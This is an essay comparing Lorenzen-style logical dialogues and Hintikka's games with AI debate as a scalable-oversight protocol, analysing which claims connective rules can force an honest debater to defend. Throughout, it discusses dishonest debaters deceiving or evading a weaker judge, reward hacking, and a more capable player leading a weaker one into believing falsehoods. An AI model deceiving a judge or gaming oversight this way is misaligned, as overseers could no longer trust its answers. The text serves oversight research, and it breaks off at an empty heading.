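# Lorenzen-style dialogues and AI debate: what the rules for logical connectives can force an honest debater to defend

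## Two kinds of argument game: logical dialogues and AI debate

Dialogical logic treats an argument as a game between two players. One player states and defends a thesis, the other challenges it, and fixed rules determine which replies each may make. The philosopher and mathematician Paul Lorenzen proposed the approach in 1958 and developed it with his student Kuno Lorenz. AI debate is a much newer idea for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner.

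The two games come from separate fields, but both depend on a guarantee that the player who is right should be able to win no matter what the other player does. In dialogical logic, part of this guarantee comes from rules for words such as "and", "or" and "if". These rules determine who must state what next. This raises the question of whether similar rules could also protect an honest AI system defending its answer against a skilled liar.

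### Lorenzen's dialogues

Lorenzen came to dialogues from a dispute about the foundations of mathematics. He sided with the constructivists, who accept a mathematical statement only when somebody can produce a construction for it, and he wanted a precise test for which statements are constructive. Krabbe's *Dialogue Logic Restituted* describes two tests that Lorenzen found too narrow. One admits only statements that some procedure can settle as true or false, and the other admits only statements for which people can always check whether a proposed proof is a proof. Lorenzen first proposed dialogues at a congress in Venice in 1958. In a paper he presented in Warsaw the next year, he widened the class of admissible statements to include those built from checkable parts, provided that two people can argue about them under rules that always produce a winner and a loser.

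The proposal included an account of what logical words mean. Textbooks usually explain "and" through truth: "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true. Krabbe points out that this explanation uses the word it is meant to explain. On Lorenzen's account, people understand "A and B" when they know how to challenge and defend it. The challenger picks either half, and whoever stated the whole must then state that half. With "A implies B", the challenger states A and the defender answers by stating B. "Or", "not", "every" and "some" have similar rules. These connective rules, which logicians call particle rules, apply to both players alike.

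Separate procedural rules cover turns, repetition, and winning and losing. A player who has no legal move on their turn loses. The procedural rule called the Formal Rule restricts only the proponent, the player who stated the thesis. The proponent may state an elementary claim, one that the game does not break down further, only after the opponent has stated it. This stops the proponent from winning by bringing in facts that the opponent never granted.

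The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) illustrates the rules with the thesis "(p and q) implies p". Let p be "Bali is warm" and q be "the passport will arrive in time". The proponent states that if Bali is warm and the passport will arrive in time, then Bali is warm. The only way to challenge an implication is to state its first half, so the opponent states that Bali is warm and the passport will arrive in time. The proponent has to answer with the second half, "Bali is warm", but cannot state it yet because the opponent has stated it only as part of a larger claim. So the proponent challenges the opponent's "and" by asking for the left half. The opponent states "Bali is warm", which is the only legal move. The proponent may now repeat this, which answers the original challenge. The opponent has no move left and loses.

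Winning one run of the game does not usually show that the thesis is a logical truth. For example, "p and (p implies p)" is not a logical truth, since p might be false, but the proponent can still win with it. If the opponent asks for the right half, the proponent wins, because the opponent has to challenge "p implies p" by stating p, and the proponent can then repeat it. If the opponent asks for the left half, the proponent loses, because the Formal Rule forbids the proponent from stating p before the opponent has. Logicians therefore distinguish a play, which is one run of the game, from a winning strategy, which is a plan that wins every run whatever the other player does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* defines a thesis as valid if the proponent has a winning strategy for it. In the play about Bali, the opponent never had a choice of moves, so that single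 play is a winning strategy.

### AI debate

Much of AI training relies on human judgement. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, or watch it attempt several backflips and say which was best, even if they could not program one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered harder tasks, where an answer is so complicated, or its flaw so subtle, that a person cannot tell whether it is right even after hearing it explained. A second AI system could criticise the answer, but the criticism may also be flawed, and the person might be unable to judge it either. Irving and colleagues proposed letting the two systems go on criticising each other until the person has enough information to decide. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues work through a case where this would matter a great deal: an AI system that does research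 inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by producing false results.

In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge along the lines of "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates are mainly a way of training the systems, which can afterwards answer questions without a debate.

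"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters who are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge may lean towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible points and counterpoints, most of which the judge never sees. The hope is that when both debaters are strong, the line they end up on is good evidence about the rest. In theory, perfect play would let a judge settle far harder questions than they could alone.

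All of this depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues state openly and regard as a matter for experiment. Their first test gave it some support in a very simple setting. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. But the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, because a revealed pixel cannot be false, whereas a debater that argues in ordinary language can also make things up.

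AI debate is an active area of research in 2026. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented debate rules with a mathematical guarantee for honest debaters on questions that break into parts in a sufficiently stable way. The same month, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments with a total of 507 human participants. Reading a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not help them. When weaker AI models judged, the results were mixed, and some models became less accurate.

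Debate has also been used in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in training where an AI model supplies the feedback, debate reduced reward hacking, where a system learns to score well without doing the task well. The same researchers still expect debaters to learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them. Rules about who must answer which claim would be one such restriction. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate as the leading method of its kind, but objects that most of the favourable results come from set-ups that hide reference material from the judge, and proposes mediation between the systems instead. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that research on supervising stronger systems should centre on what those systems can learn.

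### What the games share and where they differ

Both games give the players opposed roles and proceed by breaking a large claim into parts. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, the first debater breaks the original claim into sub-claims, and the second may pick one to argue about next. If the original claim holds whenever every sub-claim does, this closely resembles Lorenzen's rule for "and", in which one player is committed to the whole and the other chooses which part to test. The standard of success is similar too. Li and colleagues require that a debater with a correct claim be able to win by answering honestly and correctly, no matter what the other debater does. In Lorenzen's vocabulary, that debater has a winning strategy.

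The two games differ mainly in what a win establishes. A formal dialogue tests whether a thesis is valid, meaning that it holds because of its logical form, whatever its elementary claims are about. The proponent of "(p and q) implies p" has a winning strategy even if p stands for "Bali is warm" and Bali is freezing. But the proponent has no winning strategy for "Bali is warm, and if Bali is warm then Bali is warm", which is true in the real world but has the form "p and (p implies p)". A debate about holidays tests the questions that the formal dialogue sets aside: whether Bali is warm, whether the passport will come, and whether Bali is the better choice.

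Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, made the same distinction between Lorenzen's dialogues and games of persuasion. Lorenzen's dialogues determine whether a proposition follows from a given set of propositions. In a persuasion dialogue, the players offer each other substantive reasons, and the information they agree on changes as they talk. Prakken was writing about argumentation in general, thirteen years before AI debate was proposed, but AI debate is a persuasion dialogue in this sense. It also ends when a judge rules on the facts still in dispute, whereas a formal dialogue ends when a player runs out of moves.

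No published AI debate protocol appears to use Lorenzen's connective rules. Kovařík and Carey (2019) come closest in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, where they suggest borrowing rules from Prakken's work for how each new argument changes a debater's commitments. They also mention logic games as a way of proving theorems, but they do not discuss Lorenzen. *Elenchus* (2026) uses dialogues between a prover and a skeptic, roles closely related to Lorenzen's two players, but its aim is to generate knowledge bases, and no judge chooses between rival AI answers. Comparisons between the two games therefore rest on reading their rules side by side, since no experiment has yet used the connective rules in a debate.

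### Being forced to defend a claim

An honest debater asserts only what it believes is true, though it may be mistaken. A player is forced to defend a claim when the rules require it to support that claim or lose. The opponent in the Bali play was in this position when the proponent asked for the left half of "Bali is warm and the passport will arrive in time". The logician Wilfrid Hodges objected that an opponent in such dialogues is really helping the proponent. Krabbe agreed, but replied that the opponent helps only because the rules allow nothing less helpful.

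Even in this small example, the connective rules alone were not enough to trap the opponent. The rule for "implies" led the opponent to state the combined claim, and the rule for "and" let the proponent choose a half. But these rules would have forced nothing if the procedural rules had let the opponent withdraw the combined claim.

In AI debate, a debater can be forced to defend further claims even when no logical connective is involved. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, describes a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Alice, the honest player, tells the judge that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the animal is a dog, so he cannot agree, and he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle,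 and Bob then has to explain that away too. His difficulty comes from what he has said about the picture and what the judge can check, and has little to do with the logical form of his statements.

Here the pressure falls on the liar, as the designers of debate want. But an opponent could put an honest debater under the same pressure. The honest debater might have to choose between losing and defending something it believes false, or it might lose because it has to defend a true claim that it has no means of supporting. Suppose an honest debater has given an answer it believes true. Which further claims can an opponent force it to defend, and how many of those follow from the connectives in what it has said? Any others must come from the procedure, whoever settles the elementary claims, the limits on what the debater can compute, ambiguous wording, or the use of evidence that supports an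 answer without proving it.

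## Which player chooses: the rules for each connective

The connectives in an honest debater's answer determine some of the claims an opponent can force the debater to defend. Lorenzen's rules cover six connectives: "and", "or", "if", "not", "every" and "some". The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* and adds a column showing which player chooses.

| Statement | Permitted challenge | Required defence | Who chooses |
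|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State the half that the challenger asked for | Challenger |
| A or B | Ask for one of the two | State A, or state B | Defender |
| If A then B | State A | State B | Nobody |
| Not A | State A | None | Nobody |
| Every x is F | Name any case | State that this case is F | Challenger |
| Some x is F | Ask for a case | Name a case and state that it is F | Defender |

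A player owns a connective when they make the choice or statement it calls for. The rules are the same for both players, so ownership depends on who made the statement containing the connective.

### How each word shifts the burden

A player who says "A and B" must be ready to defend both halves, even though the challenger asks for only one at a time. "Every" works like a long "and". A player who says that every bridge in a county is safe must be ready to defend whichever bridge the challenger names, so one unsafe bridge is enough to lose.

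Claims with "or" and "some" are easier to defend because the defender chooses which case to support. Someone who says that the key is in the drawer or in the car has to support only one of these. Someone who says that some bridge is unsafe has to produce a witness, a particular case that makes the claim true, and the challenger cannot insist on a different one.

The defender can still lose by picking the wrong half, so the choice helps only a defender who knows which half to pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "(p and q) or (p implies p)". In a formal dialogue, a proponent who picks "p and q" loses, while one who picks "p implies p" wins. The two halves of "p and (p implies p)" likewise lead to a loss and a win, respectively.

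### How the roles turn

The rules for "if" and "not" require the challenger to state something, but give neither player a choice. Suppose Bob says, "If it is raining, the match is off." Alice challenges him by stating that it is raining. Bob can answer that the match is off, or he can challenge Alice's statement, which makes her the defender.

The rule for "not" gives the defender no defence, so the only reply to a challenge is to attack the challenger's statement. If Bob says that it is not raining, Alice challenges him by stating that it is, and Bob has to attack her statement. Krabbe gives a slightly different version, in which the defender of "not A" may answer with a statement of absurdity, so that "not A" is treated as "if A, then something absurd". In both versions, whoever challenges "not A" takes on the burden of defending A.

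The players can swap the roles of challenger and defender more than once. Take the statement "If the alarm rings whenever there is smoke, the building is safe." To challenge it, the second player has to state that if there is smoke, the alarm rings. The first player can challenge this conditional by stating that there is smoke, and may then have to defend that. So a debate that used these rules would have to keep track of who had said what, and could not give one debater the burden of proof for the whole exchange.

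### Hintikka's games

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka developed games that assign choices in the same way as Lorenzen's dialogues but end differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes them, one player, Eloise, tries to show that a sentence is true in a given situation, and the other, Abelard, tries to show that it is false. Abelard chooses at "and" and "every", and Eloise chooses at "or" and "some". The philosopher C. S. Peirce had suggested in 1898 that "every" and "some" differ in who picks the object. At "not", the players drop the word and continue with the rest of the sentence, each taking over the other's moves and winning conditions. Play stops when they reach an elementary claim, and the winner depends on whether that claim is true.

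Saarinen (1981), in *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics*, shows the role of facts using the claim that some linebacker at UCLA weighs over 250 pounds. To verify it, a player has to produce a person and be ready to verify that this person is a UCLA linebacker and weighs over 250 pounds. Hintikka called his games "language-games of seeking and finding" for this reason, and regarded Lorenzen's as parlour games. Saarinen agreed that the original dialogue rules don't refer to the world outside language, but he did not count this as a fault. Lorenzen and Lorenz were mainly defining validity, while Hintikka was defining truth.

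The two games also treat "if" differently. Players of Hintikka's games usually read "If A then B" as "Not A, or B", so the defender chooses between the two parts, as in Saarinen's diagram of a conditional. If the defender picks "not A", the players swap places and the challenger has to defend A. If the defender picks B, the challenger never has to say anything about A. Under Lorenzen's rule, the challenger has to state A before the defender says anything more. This difference doesn't affect whether a conditional is true, but it matters for honesty, because Lorenzen's challenger may have to assert something just to test the conditional.

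Lorenzen's players also take strict turns, while one of Hintikka's players may make several choices in a row. In Hintikka's games, each choice leaves a shorter sentence, so the game must end. Eloise can defend "It is raining or it is not raining" with a single choice, by looking outside and picking the half that is true. In a formal dialogue, whether the proponent can defend the same sentence depends on whether a procedural rule allows answering twice.

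AI researchers have trained systems to play Hintikka's games. *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr, 2021) describes Persephone, a system adapted from AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Persephone turns a mathematical problem stated in logic into a game between a player who tries to verify the statement and one who tries to refute it. One example has the form "there is a number m for which two smaller claims hold". The verifier picks m, and the refuter then picks which smaller claim to test. The program checks the elementary claim at the end, so the game needs no judge.

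Xu and colleagues point out that the two players generally have different sets of moves, which can make the game easier for one of them. They got better results when they designed the players' neural networks to allow for this. The same could happen in AI debate, where the rules might give an honest player a winning strategy that is harder to learn than the liar's tricks.

Logicians disagree about whether games like these explain anything. Hodges and Krabbe took opposite sides in a joint paper, where Hodges concluded that games offer helpful metaphors and representations of logical ideas but not real analyses of them. Part of the difficulty is explaining why the players would want to win. Hintikka thought of Eloise as "Myself" and Abelard as a hostile Nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* finds this story unconvincing, since Nature's motives are irrelevant.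 AI debate doesn't need such a story, because its designers don't rely on a game to define "and", and training gives both debaters a reason to win.

### A worked example

Suppose Alice, an honest debater, says of a piece of software, "The team fixed every reported fault, and for each one some test would have caught it." Users had reported a login fault and a billing fault, and the team fixed both. The help page also had a typo that nobody reported or fixed. The team had failed to run two tests before release. The sign-in test would have caught the login fault, and the invoice test the billing fault. Bob challenges Alice's claim.

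Bob first challenges the "and" by asking for the left half, so Alice states that the team fixed every reported fault. This means that, for every fault, if a user reported it, the team fixed it. Bob may choose any fault, and he chooses the login fault. Alice then has to state that if a user reported the login fault, the team fixed it. Bob challenges this by stating that a user did report it. This is true, so Alice has to defend the claim that the team fixed the login fault.

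If Bob names the typo instead, Alice has to state that if a user reported the typo, the team fixed it. To challenge her, Bob must state that a user reported the typo. Alice can dispute this, so she never has to say that the team fixed it. But she needs some way to settle whether a user reported the typo, and the connective rules do not provide one.

The right half starts the same way. Bob asks for it, names the billing fault, and states that a user reported it. Alice must then state that some test would have caught the fault. When Bob asks which test, Alice chooses, and she names the invoice test. The table lists every way the exchange can go.

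| Bob's choices | What Alice must be able to support | What Alice may avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Left half, login fault | The team fixed the login fault | Nothing |
| Left half, billing fault | The team fixed the billing fault | Nothing |
| Left half, typo | Her denial that a user reported the typo | The team fixed the typo |
| Right half, login fault | The sign-in test would have caught it | The invoice test would have caught it |
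| Right half, billing fault | The invoice test would have caught it | The sign-in test would have caught it |
| Right half, typo | Her denial that a user reported the typo | Either test would have caught the typo |

Bob can also make Alice state the larger claims along the way: each half of the original claim, the conditional about whichever fault he names, and the claim that some test would have caught that fault. But he cannot make her say that one test would have caught both faults, because she may name a different test for each.

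The more faults there are, the more claims Alice must be ready to support. With 100 reported faults and 20 tests, she must be ready to support 100 claims about repairs. For each fault, she must also be ready to support a claim that a particular test would have caught it, so she needs only 100 of the 2,000 possible claims of this kind. If the team missed a single repair, her overall claim is false, and Bob can win by naming that fault.

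### Stating what one believes false

When Bob named the typo, he had to state that a user had reported it, even if he knew that nobody had. The same rule could force an honest debater to say something it believes is false when challenging a liar.

In standard logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So an honest debater who challenges the conditional because it believes the conditional false must also believe A, and can assert A sincerely. The same goes for "not A". But a player who challenges either statement without believing it false may have to assert A without believing it. An opponent in a formal dialogue routinely makes such challenges to find out whether the thesis holds whatever the facts are. A debater may also make one when it doubts that B follows from A but has no opinion about A.

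Everyday conditionals cause more trouble, because people often reject them without believing the first half. Someone who expects the mayor to stay might still deny that taxes will fall if the mayor resigns. The clearest cases are conditionals about what would have happened, which philosophers call counterfactuals. Suppose Bob says, "If the team had run the sign-in test, it would have caught the billing fault." Alice knows that this is wrong and that the team never ran the test. Under Lorenzen's rule, she can challenge Bob only by stating that the team ran it, so she would have to either say something false or let a false claim stand.

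The natural remedy is to let her suppose A. On Krabbe's reading of the rule, the challenger grants A only "for the sake of argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* compares the challenger to an examiner who offers to assume A and asks the student to get from there to B. Medieval debates called *obligationes* already used this practice. The two sides agreed on a statement that was usually false, and one of them then had to answer questions as though it were true. The encyclopedia criticises Lorenzen for failing to separate stating from assuming and conceding, and Krabbe likewise says Lorenzen never stressed the difference between a claim and a concession.

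Marking the statement as a supposition solves the problem of sincerity, because Alice can honestly say "Suppose the team had run the sign-in test" whether or not it did. But the mark also changes what she can be made to defend, since a player who only supposes A should not have to produce evidence for it, as she might if she had asserted it.

Krabbe replaces this duty with a duty to accept consequences. In his account, the proponent asks questions that draw simpler concessions out of a concession, rather than challenging it. An opponent who has granted "A and B" must grant A when asked. An opponent who has granted "If C then D" can either grant C, and therefore D, or challenge C. In Krabbe's example, a believer grants that if God can perform any action, God can create any object. A critic then asks the believer to grant that God can perform any action, and therefore that God can create any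 object. The believer may instead challenge the claim about actions, and the critic must then argue for it. A debater can also attack a supposition as inconsistent. In the examination story, the student may ask the examiner to show that the assumption is possible.

However, treating every "if" this way would take away a defence that honest debaters sometimes need. Alice's statement "If a user reported the typo, the team fixed it" is true in standard logic because no user reported the typo. If Bob has to assert that a user did, Alice can dispute his assertion and win. If he may merely suppose it, he has nothing to defend, and Alice has to support the false claim that the team fixed the typo. The rules then put her in a losing position even though her statement was true.

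The rules could let Alice answer that Bob's supposition contradicts the agreed facts, since both sides already agree that nobody reported the typo. This would save her defense here, but it would make counterfactuals far too easy to defend. Both sides also agree that the team never ran the sign-in test, so Bob could use the same answer to win with any claim about what would have happened if the team had run it.

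Hoepelman and van Hoof, in *The Success of Failure*, propose a separate dialogue rule for everyday conditionals. The rule depends on which player stated the conditional, so it gives up Lorenzen's principle that a connective works the same way for both players. When the opponent has granted a conditional and the proponent states its first half, the opponent may refuse the second half by showing that its negation already follows from what the opponent has granted. When the proponent states a conditional, the opponent may also challenge it by trying to show that the second half follows without the first. Hoepelman and van Hoof say that counterfactuals would need still more rules, because the first half may contradict what the players have already accepted.

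A debate protocol would therefore have to distinguish at least two kinds of "if". For a plain statement about the facts, the challenger could assert the first half and then have to defend it, or the debaters could use Hintikka's version, in which the defender chooses. For a claim about what would follow in an imagined case, the challenger should be able to suppose the first half, and the defender should have to argue from it.

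Dialogues for "necessarily" and "possibly" have a device that might help keep the imagined case separate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, every statement carries a label for the context in which a player made it, and the proponent can reuse an elementary claim only in a context where the opponent has already stated it. A similar label would keep a judge from mistaking Alice's supposition about the sign-in test for her view of what happened. The debaters would still have to agree on which real facts carry over into the imagined case. For example, Alice needs them to keep the test's contents fixed while changing whether anybody ran it.

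### Why true claims stay winnable

AI debate needs rules that never force an honest player into a losing position when that player is defending a true statement or challenging a false one. For plain factual claims, the rules about which player chooses at each connective meet this need, provided that elementary claims are settled correctly and the honest player knows the relevant facts.

Under Hintikka's rules, the challenger chooses which half of an "and" is defended, and the defender chooses which half of an "or" to defend. If Alice is defending a true statement or challenging a false one, these rules let her stay in that position. When she defends a true "and", both halves are true, so she can defend whichever one Bob picks. When she challenges a false "and", at least one half is false, and she picks that one. When she defends a true "or", she picks a true half. When she challenges a false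 "or", both halves are false, so Bob has to defend a false one. "Every" works like "and", and "some" works like "or", with cases in place of halves.

When the players swap roles at "not A", Alice stays on the correct side. She moves either from defending a true "not A" to challenging a false A, or from challenging a false "not A" to defending a true A. If she is defending a true "If A then B", either A is false and she can dispute it, or B is true and she can support it. If she is challenging a false one, A is true and B is false, so she can defend A if Bob disputes it or challenge B if he supports it. Each step leaves Alice on the correct side of a shorter statement, so play eventually reaches an elementary claim, and she wins when it is checked against the facts.

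The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* sets out the general theorem that Eloise has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. Because these games always have a finite length, one player must have a winning strategy, so Abelard has one whenever the sentence is false. A strategy has to fix in advance a reply to every case Abelard might name, so when there are infinitely many cases, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once.

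Each premise of the result matters in a debate. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that the team never fixed the billing fault, and is right about everything else. Bob can name the billing fault and win, because the rule for "every" lets him choose which fault to dispute. A mistake about one test would do less harm if another test would also have caught the fault, because Alice could name that test instead. So a liar can exploit the judge's mistakes at "and" and "every", while the rules for "or" and "some" let an honest defender avoid them.

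Alice must also know the facts her choices depend on. To defend "some", for example, she needs to know which test to name, and to challenge a false "every", she needs to know which case is the exception.

Alice also has to see Bob's choices. *Logic and Games* describes a game in which Abelard picks 0 or 1 and Eloise wins by picking the same number. She can always win if she sees his number first, but neither player has a winning strategy if she has to pick without seeing it. In the software example, Alice can name the right test only after Bob has named a fault. If they had to choose at the same time, she would need a single test that caught every reported fault, which is much more than she claimed.

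Lorenzen's version of "if" also preserves the result, provided that the defender can choose between disputing A and supporting B. The connective rules allow both replies, but the procedural rules can remove one, either by limiting when a player may answer an earlier challenge or through the Formal Rule.

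## What the connective rules leave open: second answers and elementary claims

Two games can share every connective rule and still differ in which statements are valid. The usual example is the law of excluded middle, "p or not p". If p is "Bali is warm", the thesis is "Bali is warm or Bali is not warm".

### Answering the same challenge twice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a play of this thesis under each of two procedures, and both start the same way. The proponent states the thesis, and the opponent asks for one half of it. The rule for "or" lets the proponent choose which half, but the Formal Rule forbids the proponent to state "Bali is warm" because the opponent has not stated it. So the proponent states "Bali is not warm". The opponent challenges this in the only way the rule for "not" allows, by stating "Bali is warm".

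Under the stricter procedure, a player may answer only the latest challenge that is still unanswered. In this case, that challenge is the opponent's "Bali is warm", and the rule for "not" allows no answer to it. The proponent can't challenge it either, because it is an elementary claim, so the proponent has no move left and loses.

Under the looser procedure, the proponent may answer the opponent's first request again. The opponent has now stated "Bali is warm", so the Formal Rule allows the proponent to repeat it. The proponent picks the first half this time, and the opponent runs out of moves.

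The looser procedure needs a limit, since otherwise a player could repeat the same answers forever. Each player picks a number at the start, called a repetition rank, which caps how often they may challenge the same statement or answer the same challenge. The proponent needs a rank of two to win here. A higher rank would not help under the stricter procedure, because it would allow more challenges but no second answers.

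The stricter procedure produces intuitionistic, or constructive, logic, in which a claim of the form "A or B" needs support for one particular half. The looser one produces classical logic, the standard textbook logic, in which every statement is either true or false even if nobody can tell which. Rahman (2022), in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*, stresses that "or" has the same connective rule in both. A player who has chosen a half "must live with it" in the constructive version but may return to the choice in the classical one.

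Logicians have not found a decisive reason to prefer one procedure. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (2013) says that some of these games' rules "appear to be arbitrary". Saarinen thought nothing in the idea of a dialogue ruled out repeated defences, and that a ban on them would look ad hoc. Debate designers would have to choose on practical grounds, by asking which procedure helps an honest player more than a liar.

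The looser procedure would also have to change before an honest debater could use it. By the end of the winning play, the proponent has said both that Bali is not warm and that it is. An honest debater cannot assert both, so its second answer would have to replace the first.

### Changing an answer as a way of learning

A second answer lets the defender win "p or not p", but it can also let her use what she learns from her opponent's replies. Coquand (2026), in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, describes games in which Eloise, the defender, may go back on her choices after learning from Abelard's replies, while Abelard may not go back on his.

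Suppose a function f assigns a whole number, zero or higher, to each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Eloise claims that f has a lowest value. This is true of every such function, but she can't check infinitely many inputs, so she guesses that the lowest value is at input 0, where f is 10. Abelard replies with input 1, where f is 8, and Eloise switches to input 1. He replies with input 2, where f is 3, and she switches again. Her value drops with each switch, and it can't drop below zero, so eventually Abelard can't find a lower one. If the rules had held Eloise to her first guess, she would have lost while defending a true claim.

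Eloise can win even if her last guess is wrong. If Abelard's next reply is input 3, where f is 27, she wins with input 2, even if f is 0 at input 4. Her strategy works against any replies, so it establishes that a lowest value exists. But a judge who saw only the end of the exchange might wrongly conclude that the lowest value is 3.

*Interactive Realizability, Monads and Witness Extraction* (2013) describes how the logicians Stefano Berardi and Ugo de'Liguoro turned strategies of this kind into learning procedures. They drew on learning in the limit, an older idea in which a learner may change its answer repeatedly as long as it eventually settles on a correct one.

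The right to change an answer can also help a player defend something false. In an example Coquand gives from Sergei Soloviev, Eloise claims that some value of the Ackermann function is at least as large as every whole number. This is false, since there is always a larger number. But suppose Abelard can calculate his replies only with primitive recursive functions, each of which the Ackermann function eventually outgrows. Eloise tries input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on until Abelard's reply is too small to refute her. If she could answer only once, then whatever input she picked, some opponent of this kind would beat her. Coquand concludes that a player with more computing resources can lead a weaker one to believe a false statement.

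Without this restriction, Abelard could answer every guess with a larger number, and Eloise would never win. So second answers are safest when the opponent is strong enough to refute each new answer. AI debate aims for this by matching two equally capable systems, but the judge is weaker than both and could not do the refuting in the opponent's place.

### Revising answers in a debate

The case for holding debaters to their answers comes from experience with evasion. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, in which people stood in for AI debaters and argued over physics puzzles. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. In early, free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving a definite answer. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's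 density varied, one such debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question to gain time.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a procedure called cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the other debater from an earlier point in the debate, which has not seen where the argument went. A liar then has to settle the details of its story in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. The procedure also forces a debater to take a position on a question it might otherwise avoid.

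But a strict ban on revision would hurt honest debaters who make mistakes. Suppose Alice says that some test would have caught the billing fault, and Bob asks which one. She names the sign-in test because she believes it opens an invoice, and Bob shows that it doesn't. The invoice test would have caught the fault, so Alice's original claim is true. If she can't change her answer, she has to defend a false claim about the sign-in test or lose. The rule for "some" lets her choose the test, but the debate procedure determines whether she can choose again after Bob corrects her.

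People cannot be copied as they were ten minutes ago, so when a debater in the 2019 trials received an unexpected answer in cross-examination, the debate instead went back to the round the question was about. The other debater confirmed the answer, and the two replayed the debate from there. This fixed the answer and let the questioner choose new moves in light of it. The method relied on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could have kept going back to stop the debate from ending.

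A repetition rank would set a firm limit instead of relying on good faith. With a rank of two, Alice could recover from one mistake about the tests, but a liar could also retract one answer without penalty. With a rank of 20, a liar could name all 20 tests in turn. Bob could refute them all, but this would take up a lot of the judge's time. A debate could reduce this burden by requiring debaters to openly withdraw an answer before replacing it, so that the judge can see how often each has changed its answer.

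### Four ways to settle an elementary claim

The connective rules cannot settle an elementary claim. The table uses Alice's claim that the team fixed the login fault to show what she would need under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What Alice needs in order to rely on "The team fixed the login fault" |
|---|---|
| Formal Rule | Bob has already stated it |
| Hintikka's games | It is true in the situation under discussion |
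| Material dialogues | A reason of the kind the rules require for such claims |
| AI debate | The judge accepts it |

The Formal Rule lets the players finish a play without settling whether an elementary claim is true. The proponent in the Bali play won by repeating the opponent's words, without anyone checking whether the claims about the weather were true. Everything the opponent states comes from challenging the thesis or from concessions agreed on at the start. So a proponent who can always win has shown that the thesis follows from its own parts and those concessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Plato's *Gorgias*, where the best support for an assertion is that the opponent has already conceded it.

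The same rule could make an honest debater lose when defending an ordinary fact. Alice can state that the team fixed the login fault only if Bob has stated it first, and he has no reason to do so. If he never does, she loses, even though the claim is true and she may have the repair record.

Hintikka's games rely on a model, a specification of which elementary claims are true in a given situation. This works well for defining truth, because the definition does not require anyone to consult the model. A debate about real software has no such specification. Someone has to find out whether the team fixed the fault, and the rules have to determine who does this and what they may rely on.

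### Agreement between debaters

The 2019 trials used a rule that resembles the Formal Rule: in both games, a player gains the right to use a claim because the other side has accepted it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it, and could look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing the overall strength of each case. Cross-examination helped by adding to the claims that both debaters accepted.

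But the Formal Rule only permits the proponent to repeat a claim, while the instruction to the judges treats agreement as proof that the claim is true. In the play about "p or not p", the opponent stated "Bali is warm" only to challenge "Bali is not warm", and the proponent then copied it. Under the 2019 instruction, a judge might count this as agreement and conclude that Bali is warm, although neither player had offered evidence for it or necessarily believed it. A debate that combined the two rules would have to distinguish statements a player makes to challenge a claim from those a player makes to accept one.

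Barnes and colleagues knew that their assumption could be false. They argued that judges need to rule well only when one debater is honest, because if lying usually loses to honesty in those debates, honesty is the best strategy however the judge chooses between two liars. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect the training of AI systems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two AI models are equally able and that one is truthful. It proposes instead that a single AI system prove its answer to the verifier.

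Two honest debaters with similar training may believe the same false claim. Neither would then challenge it, and the judge would accept it without examining it.

### The objection that dialogues have no content

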